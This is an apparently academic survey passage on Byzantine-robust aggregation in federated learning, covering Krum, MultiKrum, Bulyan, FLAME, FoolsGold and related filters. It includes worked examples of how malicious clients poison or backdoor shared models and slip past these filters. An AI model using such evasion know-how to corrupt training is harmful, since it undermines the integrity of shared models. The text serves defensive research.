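Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, selects one of the updates that clients sent. A simpler rule would choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule can withstand one attacker but not two. It always chooses the update nearest to the plain average of all the updates, and attackers can move that average.

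In the example, suppose one malicious client sends 100 and the other sends 13.4. The average of the nine values is then also 13.4, so the rule chooses the second attacker's value, which is ten times the highest honest one. The rule won't select the first attacker's value, but that value raises the average to match the second attacker's.

One remedy would be to examine every group of n − f updates and use the most compact group. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, however, there are about 17 trillion such groups. Krum needs only the 4,950 distances between pairs of clients. For each client it computes a score that ignores remote updates:

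score of client i = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates closest to xᵢ

The server then uses the update with the lowest score. With nine clients and f = 2, each score covers the five nearest updates. If the attackers send 100, each of the two clients that sent 1.0 scores 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.10, the lowest score. The attackers' updates are at distance zero from each other, but the other four of each attacker's five nearest updates are honest, so each attacker scores about 39,000.

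Blanchard and colleagues' proof uses the honest majority twice. An honest client's score counts its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and leaves out f + 1 other clients. At most f of those are malicious, so at least one is honest. Every neighbour, even a malicious one, is therefore at least as close as some honest update, and the score stays low if honest updates lie close together. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) explains that Krum subtracts 2 for this reason. With one more neighbour, the f clients left out could all be malicious.

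The second use applies when Krum selects a malicious update. That update's score must be no higher than any honest client's, and at least n − 2f − 2 of its neighbours are honest. If 2f + 2 < n, at least one neighbour is honest, so the selected update must be near at least one honest update. Krum can therefore tolerate up to 3 attackers among 9 clients, or 48 among 100.

Krum's guarantee also requires the honest updates to be much less noisy than the gradient is large. Let g be the true gradient and s the typical distance between an honest client's estimate and g. The condition is η·s < ‖g‖, where

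η = √( 2 [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ] )

Krum's proof requires ηs < ‖g‖, where g is the true gradient, s is the spread of the honest estimates, and η depends on the numbers of clients and attackers. The angle between the expected update and the true gradient is then at most arcsin(ηs/‖g‖). In the example with two attackers among nine clients, η is about 6.1 and the honest average is about 6.6 times the honest spread, so the condition only just holds. With 100 clients, η is about 21 if 10 are attackers and 14 even if none are, which suggests that the condition is stricter than Krum needs. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether a smaller factor would do. The proof also assumes that all honest estimates come from the same distribution, so it does not cover clients whose data differ.

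Clients can make the noise ten times smaller by using a hundred times as many examples per update. But the gradient shrinks towards zero as the model improves, while the noise may not, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that training reaches a region where the error is almost flat, and that attackers can exploit the noise there to bias the choice. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that practitioners stop training when accuracy on test data begins to fall, so an attack that works only at the end does little harm. This reply is only partly convincing, because requiring the gradient to be 21 times the noise is demanding, and the condition may fail long before accuracy stops improving.

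### MultiKrum

Krum discards every update but one, so it loses the main benefit of averaging, which is that the noise in separate updates partly cancels. MultiKrum computes the same scores and averages the m updates with the lowest ones:

MultiKrum = (1/m) × the sum of the m lowest-scoring updates

A common choice for MultiKrum is m = n − f, which rejects as many clients as the server believes could be malicious. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use n − f − 2. In their test on pictures of clothing, with 11 honest clients and f set to 2, MultiKrum was almost as accurate as plain averaging, while the coordinate-wise median was noticeably less accurate.

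The rules give these results in the nine-client example, where the honest average is 1.04:

| Rule | Attackers send 100 | Attackers send 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 23.03 | 1.10 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| MultiKrum, keeping seven | 1.04 | 1.17 |

Against the 100s, MultiKrum rejects both attackers and returns the exact honest average. When the attackers send 1.3, it keeps both of them and rejects the honest clients that sent 0.8 and 0.9. The three values at 1.3 are at zero distance from one another, which lowers their scores, while the clients at the other end have fewer close neighbours. Krum returns 1.2, a value sent by an honest client, but selects it only because the attackers' values make that client look more central than it is. None of the robust rules does better than plain averaging in this column. The errors are all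 small, as the minority assumption implies, but MultiKrum has a detection rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 29 per cent.

### Bulyan

A distance between whole updates combines the differences in all parameters, so an update can be far off in one parameter without being unusually distant overall. Suppose honest updates to a model with a million parameters typically differ from their average by 0.01 in each parameter. Their distance from the average is then 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. A malicious update that matches the honest average in every other parameter can be off by 10 in one, a thousand times the normal variation, and still be no farther from the average than an honest update, so Krum may select it.

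*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) identified this weakness and proposed Bulyan as a remedy. According to the paper, training may converge, as Krum's proof guarantees, but to a bad model. A neural network can have many parameter settings where the gradient is zero, and a large error in a few parameters may steer training towards a poor one. The coordinate-wise median prevents such an error by keeping each parameter between two honest values.

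Bulyan combines the two approaches. With the counts that El-Mhamdi and colleagues use, it works as follows:

1. The server runs Krum, sets the winning update aside and runs Krum again on the rest, until it has selected n − 2f − 2 updates.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f − 2 values closest to that median.

With 10 attackers among 100 clients, the server selects 78 updates and then averages the 58 most central values of each parameter. In its last run, Krum chooses among 2f + 3 updates, the smallest n that satisfies 2f + 2 < n.

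Krum may select all f malicious updates, so the selected group needs at least 2f + 1 members to have an honest majority and ensure that its median lies between honest values. The group has n − 2f − 2 members, so Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3. El-Mhamdi and colleagues state that Bulyan's second step reduces an attacker's leeway in any one parameter by a factor of √d.

The price is that Bulyan tolerates only about half as many attackers as the other rules:

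| Rule | Condition | Most attackers among 9 clients | Most attackers among 100 clients | Needs a value for f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | 4 | 49 | No |
| Trimmed mean | f < n/2 | 4 | 49 | Yes |
| Geometric median | f < n/2 | 4 | 49 | No |
| Krum (2017 proof) | 2f + 2 < n | 3 | 48 | Yes |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 1 | 24 | Yes |

Bulyan's guarantee does not cover the nine-client example, because tolerating two attackers requires at least 11 clients. When Li and colleagues compared eight robust rules, they had every client take part in every round so that random sampling would not break such limits in some rounds.

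El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that Krum's weaker guarantee may be enough against attackers with ordinary resources. They estimate that finding the most harmful update that Krum would still accept takes about 10²⁰ operations per round for 100 clients and a billion parameters. But an attacker does not need the most harmful update. Shome and Eiers describe attacks that use only the average and spread of honest clients' values for each parameter. Computing these takes little computation for anyone who can see or estimate those values.

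### The 2026 bounds for Krum and MultiKrum

Practitioners have long preferred MultiKrum to Krum. In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a slower version of MultiKrum that repeats Krum m times, but left open the usual version, which computes the scores once. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved in 2019 that the usual version has the same kind of guarantee as Krum, and that guarantee also requires low noise and identically distributed honest updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives a resilience result for an adapted version that tolerates any minority of attackers.

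Bareilles and colleagues describe their 2026 result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. In view of the earlier work that is too broad, but they do give the standard rule something new, a finite limit on its robustness coefficient. This limit needs no assumption about the size of the gradient or the distribution of the honest updates. It holds for every f below n/2 and every m up to n − f, and Krum is the case m = 1. (Their score counts one more neighbour than Krum's original score.)

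The central part of the proof has three steps:

1. An honest client's average squared distance to its n − f nearest updates, counting its own, is no more than its average squared distance to the honest group. Averaged over all honest clients, the second quantity is twice the honest variance. The selected updates have the lowest scores, so their average score is also at most twice the honest variance.
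2. The n − f updates nearest to a selected one and the n − f honest updates both come from the same n clients. They must therefore have at least (n − f) + (n − f) − n = n − 2f members in common. This is where the proof uses the majority.
3. A selected update with a low score is thus close to at least n − 2f honest updates, which limits its distance from the honest average.

The result is a coefficient of at most (√2 + 1)²(n − f)/(n − 2f), or about 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f), for any m. A second argument gives a lower limit when m is large. For 100 clients, with MultiKrum keeping n − f updates, the formulas place the coefficients in these ranges:

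| Attackers | Lowest possible for any rule | Krum | MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 to 5.89 | 0.04 to 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.20 to 6.56 | 0.50 to 2.62 |
| 40 | 2 | 4.45 to 17.5 | 2 to 17.3 |

MultiKrum's range is lower in every row, which fits practitioners' preference for it. But the ranges overlap, so they do not prove that MultiKrum is more robust. At 40 attackers the two upper limits are almost the same. The true coefficients are unknown, and Bareilles and colleagues also pose the problem of finding them for the geometric median, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median.

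At least some of the upper limits are loose. If f is zero and MultiKrum keeps every update, it computes the plain average of the honest clients' updates and makes no error, yet the formula gives a coefficient of 1. This looseness carries over to the permanent error term in training, 4κG². With 10 attackers among 100 clients, MultiKrum's proven limit allows about 10.5G², while an ideal rule might reach 0.5G². Experiments cannot close this gap because they test particular attacks, while the coefficient covers the worst possible one.

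The lower limit for MultiKrum comes from the following case. Suppose 80 honest clients send 0, 10 honest clients send −1, and 10 attackers send 0.99. Because 0.99 is slightly closer to 0 than −1 is, MultiKrum keeps all 10 attackers and rejects the 10 honest clients that sent −1. The honest average is −0.11, but MultiKrum returns +0.11, which moves the model in the wrong direction. The median and the plain average would both return approximately zero, with half the error.

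## Clustering-based filters

In a clustering-based filter, the server groups similar updates, usually keeps one group, and averages its members. The number of clients rejected therefore depends on the updates, whereas MultiKrum rejects a fixed number in every round, even when no client is malicious.

### From most clients to the largest group

The server cannot tell by looking at a group whether its members are honest, so most of these filters select the largest group, assuming it is honest because most clients are. An honest majority does not guarantee this. Suppose six of ten clients are honest, but they have two kinds of data, so their updates form two groups of three. If the four attackers send nearly identical updates, they form the largest group despite being a minority.

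A stricter filter keeps a group only if it contains more than half of the clients. Such a group may still contain every attacker and leave only honest clients outside, as in the earlier split of six zeros and four ones. The filter separates honest clients from attackers correctly only if all honest clients fall into one group (premise 2 of the argument for detection) and all attackers fall outside it (premise 3).

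Many filters measure similarity by the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two updates u and v:

cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine distance between two updates is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Making an update a hundred times longer does not change its cosine distance from any other update, so a filter that clusters updates by cosine distance needs a separate limit on length.

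### Auror

Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), in *AUROR*, proposed an early filter that examines each parameter separately:

1. For each parameter, the server divides the clients' values into two groups with k-means, a method that makes the total squared distance between the values and their own group's average as small as it can.
2. If the averages of the two groups differ by more than a threshold, the server treats the parameter as informative and marks the clients in the smaller group as suspicious for that parameter.
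3. If a client is suspicious for more than half of the informative parameters, the server classifies it as malicious and trains without it.

The threshold is necessary because k-means always returns two groups, even when every client is honest. But the right threshold depends on how much honest values vary. Shen and colleagues used 0.02 for handwritten digits and 0.0045 for traffic signs, and an operator with new data would have to find another value.

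Auror was tested with 30 clients, of which 10 to 30 per cent were malicious and tried to make the model confuse one class with another. Auror identified all the malicious clients, and the final model was at most 3 percentage points less accurate than one trained without an attack. However, each malicious client trained only on mislabelled images of a single class, so its updates were very different from those of a client with ordinary data. When the attackers labelled 7s as 8s, 64 parameters were informative, all in the model's final layer.

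Shen and colleagues state that Auror works only if the share of attackers is below one half and above a lower limit that depends on the dataset. Below this limit, the attackers shift the values too little for the server to notice. They argue that such a small group also does little harm, and that an attacker who mislabels only some of its data also weakens its own attack. Both arguments express premise 3 as a trade-off, in which whatever makes an update harder to detect is assumed to make it less harmful.

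### Ten clients, four cases

A simplified filter with ten clients and one parameter shows how this logic can fail. The server splits the ten values into two groups with k-means. If the groups' averages are more than 0.5 apart, it excludes the smaller group. Otherwise it keeps all ten clients. In the table, clients "near 1" send values between 0.8 and 1.2 that average exactly 1.

| Case | Honest clients | Attacker | Who is excluded | Server's result | Honest average |
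|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seven near 1; three send 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 | None | Three honest clients | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 2 | Nine near 1 | Sends 5 | The attacker | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Nine near 1 | Sends 1.2 | Nobody | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Eight near 1; one sends 3 | Sends 1.6 | The honest client that sent 3 | 1.07 | 1.22 |

In the first case, the honest clients differ because their data differ. The filter treats the three in the smaller group as attackers, which gives a false-positive rate of 30 per cent, and the model learns nothing from their data. A higher threshold would include them, but it would also include attackers at the same distance.

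The filter was designed for the second case, in which honest clients form one group and the attacker is far outside it. Here the filter makes no mistakes.

In the third case, the attacker sends a value that an honest client might have sent. K-means still produces two groups, but their averages are only about 0.2 apart, so the filter excludes nobody. Without the threshold, the filter would have excluded the attacker and two honest clients, who sent 1.1 and 1.2. The error of 0.02 is small, but the attacker can repeat it in every round and for many parameters.

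The fourth case combines both mistakes. The filter forms only two groups, so the unusual honest client takes up one and the attacker falls into the other with everyone else. The detection rate is zero and the false-positive rate is 11 per cent. If the unusual client had sent an ordinary value, the filter would have caught the attacker, because 1.6 is 0.6 away from the average of the others. The filter also makes the result worse, giving an average of 1.07, while the plain average of all ten values is 1.26, much closer to the honest average of 1.22.

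Allowing three groups would separate the attacker from the main group in the fourth case. But if the filter still kept only the largest group, it would continue to exclude the honest client that sent 3.

### FLAME and the number of groups

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) argues against fixing the number of groups in advance. Suppose a filter always forms two groups, and attackers insert two different backdoors. Counting the honest updates, there are then three kinds of update, so at least two kinds must share a group. This does no harm if the two backdoors share one, so the argument shows a risk, not a certain failure. In one of the paper's examples, some attackers send random models as decoys, k-means puts these in one group, and the backdoored models end up in the other group with the honest ones. This is the fourth case above, with the random models in place of the unusual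 honest client.

Their second objection is that a filter that always discards the smaller of two groups removes honest clients when no client is malicious. Auror's threshold reduces this problem but does not solve it, because groups of honest clients can also be far apart.

FLAME has three steps:

1. **Filtering.** The server computes the cosine distance between every two clients' models and applies HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and labels isolated points as outliers. HDBSCAN does not need the number of groups in advance, but FLAME requires a group to contain more than half of the clients. With 100 clients, the server keeps a group of at least 51 and rejects the rest.
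2. **Clipping.** The server finds the median length of all the updates, including the rejected ones, and shortens every longer update that passed the filter to this length. With an honest majority, attackers cannot raise this median without limit.
3. **Noise.** After averaging, the server adds random noise to the model's parameters, in proportion to the median length, to blur any backdoor that remains.

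The last two steps are needed because the filter can miss attackers. Nguyen and colleagues state that no one can guarantee detection of every backdoored model, since an attacker controls the direction and length of its update. They designed the filter to remove only models whose updates point in a very different direction from the rest, which they expect to do the most harm. Their proof that noise removes the remaining backdoors covers only linear models, so they rely on experiments for neural networks.

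One experiment used network traffic from household devices, with 40 malicious clients among 100. When the server only added noise, it needed so much to eliminate the backdoor that accuracy fell to 54 per cent. When it also used filtering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

They also varied the share of attackers from 25 to 60 per cent in image classification, word prediction and detecting attacks on household devices. Below 50 per cent, the server accepted only honest models and the backdoor never worked. At exactly 50 per cent, it accepted every model. Above 50 per cent, the defence failed because attackers formed the majority group. In image classification, the filter still rejected some malicious models, because the attackers' data differed and their models did not all resemble one another.

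*FLAME* uses "true-positive rate" for the share of rejected models that are malicious, which is usually called precision. In a test with 40 attackers among 100 clients and up to eight backdoors, the reported rate is 95.2 per cent and the filter admitted no attackers. It therefore rejected 42 models, 40 of them malicious. By the usual definitions, the detection rate was 100 per cent and the false-positive rate was 2 out of 60, or about 3 per cent.

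The filter did far worse when the attackers' models ranged from clearly abnormal to nearly ordinary, leaving no gap between them and the honest clients' models. In this test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious. The filter alone caught none of them and rejected so many honest clients that only about a third of those accepted were honest, and the backdoor worked every time. With clipping and noise added, the filter still missed almost all the attackers, but the attack success rate fell to zero. FLAME's protection in this test therefore came almost entirely from limiting the harm of each update.

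### FoolsGold

FoolsGold treats clients as suspect when their updates are too similar, which is the reverse of the usual approach. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, reason that honest clients have different data, while a single attacker's fake clients share one goal, so the fake clients' updates should resemble one another more than honest updates do.

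The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far and calculates the cosine similarity between these totals, which is one minus the cosine distance. It then gives each client a weight that depends on its closest match:

preliminary weight of client i = 1 − the highest similarity between client i and any other client

Before this step, the server reduces the penalty for honest clients that happen to resemble an attacker. Afterwards, it divides all the weights by the largest one and pushes values near 0 to 0 and values near 1 to 1.

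Suppose eight honest clients and two fake ones take part. The fake clients have a similarity of 0.99 to each other, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.2. The preliminary weight is 0.8 for each honest client and 0.01 for each fake one. Dividing by 0.8 gives 1 and 0.0125, and the final adjustment reduces the fake clients' weight to zero. If the attacker withdraws one fake client, the other no longer has a close match. Its preliminary weight rises to 0.8, the same as an honest client's, so its final weight is 1.

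Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold stopped an attacker with 990 fake clients against ten honest ones, but performed worst against a single malicious client, which it could not tell from an honest one. On a network-intrusion dataset, it also penalised an honest client for resembling the lone attacker. They recommend combining FoolsGold with a method designed for a limited number of attackers, such as MultiKrum.

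FoolsGold does not need attackers to be a minority, because it assumes instead that attackers send similar updates and honest clients do not. It can therefore stop 990 attackers among 1,000 clients without contradicting the rule that no method can withstand an even split between attackers and honest clients. That rule applies when attackers may send anything, including updates that differ from one another as much as honest ones do. Fung and colleagues note that attackers can make their updates less similar, but they expect this to weaken the attack.

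FoolsGold also requires nearly the opposite of premise 2, because it works best when honest updates are far apart. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, it reduced the attack success rate to zero on posts by different Reddit users, whose language varies widely. But on CIFAR-10 photographs, which were distributed to clients at random, the backdoor worked every time.

### The older filters in recent tests

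In *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested FLAME and FoolsGold with ten clients per round, two of them malicious. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, FLAME kept the attack success rate between 2 and 4 per cent. With FoolsGold, the server accepted every malicious model, and the rate was between 64 and 93 per cent. MultiKrum, which does no clustering, did as well as FLAME, with rates between 2 and 3 per cent.

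In the same tests, Zhang and colleagues added to FoolsGold a form of clipping that shortens unusually long updates to about the length of the shortest update in the round. FoolsGold still accepted all the malicious models, but the attack success rate fell sharply, to between 3 and 9 per cent.

FLAME's filter reduced accuracy when nobody attacked. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in many classes, the model trained with FLAME reached 49.5 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent with FoolsGold.

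Auror did badly even in the older comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, where the backdoor worked every time on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, using Auror instead of no defence raised the backdoor's success rate from 82 to 100 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 90 to 26 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a filter which removes honest models but misses malicious ones increases the attackers' share of the average.

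A more recent filter, DPFLA, also divides the updates into two groups with k-means and keeps the larger. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, of which up to two were malicious in any round. DPFLA reached 81 per cent accuracy against one attack, about the same as with no attackers. Against two others, whose updates stay close to honest ones, it reached only 40 and 41 per cent. Plain averaging reached 37 and 43 per cent, so the filter gave almost no protection against those two attacks.

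Results for the same rule can vary greatly between papers. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also tested MultiKrum against backdoors in CIFAR-10, but with a different neural network and 20 clients per round. One attack succeeded at least 26 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent in the 2025 test, and another succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent. A good result for a filter in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

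Hu and colleagues' own filter, FAROS, still depends on an honest majority in each round. It first amplifies the largest parameter changes in each update, more strongly when the updates look alike, so that a hidden backdoor stands out. It then finds a core group of clients that are closest to all the others, averages their updates, and keeps the clients nearest to that average. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed below 5 per cent in the main tests. Starting from a core group is safer than starting from a single client, but if attackers resemble the honest clients closely enough to join the core, their updates become part of the average used to select clients.

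### GShield: a profile from the opening rounds

*GSHIELD* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) uses the first few rounds of training (5, 10 or 15 in its tests) to learn what honest updates look like. It assumes that no client attacks during these rounds. The server compares how the clients changed the model's last layer, divides the clients into two groups with k-means, and keeps the larger, denser group. It records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that group's similarity scores, each averaged over the opening rounds.

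In later rounds, the server accepts client i only if its own similarity score sᵢ satisfies

|sᵢ − μ| ÷ σ ≤ z

where z is a chosen limit. If μ is 0.80, σ is 0.05 and z is 2, the server accepts scores from 0.70 to 0.90. It would reject an update with a score of 0.95 for being too similar to the others, as well as one with a score of 0.60 for being too different.

This gives GShield a fixed standard, so in later rounds it doesn't have to treat the largest group as honest or force a split when there is nothing to separate. Sameera and colleagues tested it with 50 clients, half of whom took part in each round, and attackers who relabelled one class as another. The first five rounds were free of attacks, and in the rounds that followed 25 per cent of clients were malicious. The table gives the percentage of test examples from the attacked class that the model still classified correctly. The first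 two datasets contain network traffic, and the other two contain images.

| Dataset | Coordinate-wise median | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 76.8 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 83.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 83.5 | 85.0 | 92.3 |
| EMNIST digits | 85.7 | 87.3 | 97.9 |

GShield's advantage is large on the first dataset and moderate on the others. Some of it may come from the test design, since all the methods had attack-free opening rounds but only GShield used them to build a profile. The results on the first dataset are erratic. With FLAME, the model recognised 36 per cent of the attacked class when 5 per cent of clients were malicious, but 75 per cent when 10 per cent were. A defence should not work twice as well against more attackers, so results probably vary a lot by chance between runs. The paper measures the model's performance, not which clients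 the server rejects, so these results do not give GShield's detection rate or false-positive rate.

GShield still needs premise 2 in two forms. Honest clients must form one group in the opening rounds, and they must keep behaving as they did then. The first requirement is strange because the method already assumes that all clients are honest at that stage. In the first of the ten-client cases, GShield would leave the three honest clients in the smaller group out of the profile and might reject them for the rest of training. The second requirement may fail as training progresses, because noise may make up more of each update and make honest updates less alike.

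GShield also needs premise 3, since an attacker whose similarity score falls within the accepted range stays in. It relies less explicitly than FLAME on attackers being a minority, but the tests include at most 25 per cent malicious clients and do not show whether it works without an honest majority. An attacker active from the first round violates the method's starting assumption, however few clients it controls.

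### EnCAgg: a few clients known to be honest

EnCAgg replaces the largest group with the group around a few clients that the server already knows to be honest. It needs at least two such clients. They serve a purpose similar to that of clean reference data, but the server does not have to see their data. The method works in five steps:

1. The server reduces each gradient to two numbers, using the two directions in which the clients' gradients vary most.
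2. It measures the distances between the known honest clients and takes one of the smaller distances as a radius. With five known clients there are ten distances, and the setting used in the experiments selects the second smallest.
3. It groups gradients with DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm that links points lying within this radius of one another. It then identifies the honest group by its connection or closeness to the two known clients whose distance set the radius.
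4. From that group it keeps only gradients within three times the radius of a known honest client. This prevents attackers from forming a chain that starts near the honest group and leads far away from it.
5. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group, and the server runs DBSCAN again. The artificial points can connect isolated honest clients to the group, but the server leaves them out of the final average.

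The last step addresses the problem of unusual honest clients. In the fourth ten-client case, an artificial point between the main group and the client that sent 3 might bring that client back in, but it might also bring in the attacker at 1.6, which is closer. The step helps only if attackers are farther from the honest group than isolated honest clients are. In a test on news recommendation with 10 per cent malicious clients, removing the artificial points lowered performance by only about 0.1 percentage points.

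Because the known clients identify the honest group, attackers can outnumber honest clients without automatically taking over. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was 81.6 per cent without attackers, between 80.6 and 81.9 per cent with up to 10 per cent of clients malicious, and between 80.4 and 81.5 per cent with up to 60 per cent malicious. With 60 per cent malicious, no defence that relied only on the clients' updates exceeded 18 per cent accuracy. On news recommendation, a standard measure of ranking quality, where 50 is chance, fell only from 65.3 to 62.3 as the malicious share rose from 5 to 80 per cent.

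These percentages are upper limits on the share of active attackers. Each malicious client decided in every round whether to attack or behave honestly, so many rounds had fewer active attackers. The comparison also favours EnCAgg, because most of the other methods had no trusted clients. The server would need a dependable way to choose trusted clients, such as a contract with particular hospitals. Choosing them by their past updates would bring back the problem the method is meant to avoid.

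EnCAgg therefore replaces premise 1 with knowledge about particular clients, but it still requires honest updates from other clients to lie near those of the known clients. If the known clients are all large city hospitals, an honest small rural hospital may fall outside the group.

The method still depends on premise 3, and reducing a model's millions of parameters to two numbers makes that premise harder to satisfy. An update can look ordinary in those two numbers and still differ greatly from the others in the information the server has discarded. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested attackers that knew the method and exploited this weakness. The method's accuracy was 97.5 per cent when 10 per cent of clients were malicious and 94.7 per cent when up to 60 per cent were, while the other methods scored between 70 and 76 per cent. The tests measured overall model performance and did not include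 backdoors.

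## Honest differences and attacks that stay within them

Honest updates differ partly because each client usually computes its gradient from a random batch of its examples. Because of this noise, even two clients with the same kind of data send different updates. Honest updates also differ because of heterogeneity, meaning that clients hold different kinds of data. This difference would remain even if every client used all of its data in every round. Premise 2, that honest updates lie close together, requires both differences to be small.

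Every guarantee has to assume some limit on heterogeneity. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (2024) points out that without one, Byzantine clients could send anything and pass for honest clients with unusual data.

Large differences between honest clients can make a robust rule fail even when nobody attacks. Suppose 51 clients send 1 and 50 send −1. The average is about 0.01, but the median is 1, and Krum must return either 1 or −1. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found the same problem in training. They used 20 honest clients and a set of handwritten digits in which some digits were much rarer than others. With the coordinate-wise median, accuracy was 97.7 per cent when the clients had similar data but 80.4 per cent when their data differed, because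 the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent in both cases.

### Gradient dissimilarity

The earlier bound requires the variance of honest gradients to be at most G² for every setting of the model's parameters. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that no such limit exists even for some very simple problems. In their example, two honest clients fit a line with one parameter, θ. The first client's gradient is θ, and the second's is always 0 because its single data point carries no information about θ. The variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ moves away from zero.

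They therefore use a measure with two numbers, called (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity. The honest clients satisfy it if, for every setting θ,

(1/|H|) Σ_{i in H} ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇L_H(θ)‖²

Here H is the set of honest clients and |H| is their number. Lᵢ is client i's loss, L_H is the average of the honest losses, and ∇ is the gradient. In words, the variance of the honest gradients is at most a constant G² plus B² times the squared length of the average honest gradient.

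G limits the disagreement that remains at the best model, where the average gradient is zero, and B limits how fast disagreement grows away from that point. In the example, the average gradient is θ/2 and its squared length, θ²/4, equals the variance, so G is 0 and B is 1. The simpler measure is the special case where B is 0. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) describes the two-number version as standard in federated learning.

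### The breakdown point falls below one half

Allouah and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error under (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

The breakdown point is the familiar 1/2 when B is 0, but it falls to 1/3 when B is 1 and to 1/6 when B is 2. With 100 clients, these limits allow at most 49, 33 and 16 attackers, respectively.

A nine-client example shows why. It simplifies their proof, and it uses a model with one parameter:

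- Three clients have a loss that is lowest at 0.
- Three clients have a completely flat loss, so their gradient is always zero.
- Three clients have a loss that is lowest at 1,000.

The best setting for the honest clients is 0 if the clients that favour 1,000 are malicious, and 1,000 if the clients that favour 0 are malicious. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so the attackers can make the error as large as they like, as with the earlier zeros and ones.

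Attackers are only a third of the clients here, but the three clients with flat losses don't favor any setting. That leaves only three honest clients whose data do, the same number as the attackers. In either case, half of the honest clients have a gradient of zero, as in the two-client example, so B is 1. In general, this construction gives B² = (n − 2f)/f, which rearranges to f/n = 1/(2 + B²).

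With six clients, one of them an attacker, B is 2. Four honest clients have flat losses, and the attacker has to match only the fifth. Similarly, if only one honest hospital among six treats a certain rare disease, an attacker that reports contrary evidence about the disease could be as credible as that hospital. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) states the general point: "Byzantine clients cannot be distinguished from honest clients with outlying losses."

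Below the breakdown point, some error is still unavoidable. For losses with a single best setting, the trained model's loss exceeds the lowest possible honest loss by at least

(1/(8μ)) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

in the worst case, where μ measures how sharply the honest loss curves. For 100 clients, the middle factor takes these values:

| Attackers | B = 0 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
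| 10 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 4 |
| 33 | 0.97 | 33 | No guarantee |
| 40 | 2 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

B hardly matters when there is one attacker, but it matters a great deal as the number of attackers approaches the limit.

Known rules may fail well before the limit. For a rule with robustness coefficient κ, the proof by Allouah and colleagues requires κB² to be less than 1 and shows that the permanent error is then at most κG²/(1 − κB²). With 10 attackers among 100 clients, an ideal rule would have a coefficient of 0.125 and could tolerate any B below 2.8. MultiKrum's proven coefficient is 2.62, so the proof covers it only for B below 0.62.

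Allouah and colleagues tested four robust rules on handwritten digits, giving each of ten honest clients images of a single digit and adding between one and nine attackers. All four rules failed once attackers exceeded a quarter of the clients. This is consistent with a breakdown point below one half, but it does not confirm the formula, because other rules might not fail.

B can also depend on how the clients train. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) finds that, in the regression problems it covers, one part of heterogeneity grows with the model's current error, and this part shrinks as clients use more fresh samples in each round. Its convergence bound holds for any minority of attackers if the aggregation rule is good enough. This is compatible with the 1/(2 + B²) limit, because that limit concerns the worst losses that a given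 B allows, and regression with plenty of fresh data is an easier case.

### Updates inside the honest spread

Premise 3 is that a harmful update lies measurably outside the honest ones. A small shift is hard to detect when honest values vary widely. Suppose honest clients' values for one parameter follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a malicious client's values follow the same curve shifted upwards by 0.5. A filter set to flag the top 5 per cent of honest values would catch the malicious client only about 13 per cent of the time. No other test of a single value can do better at the same false-positive rate. As the shift shrinks to zero, the detection rate falls to 5 per cent, which is no better than flagging clients at random.

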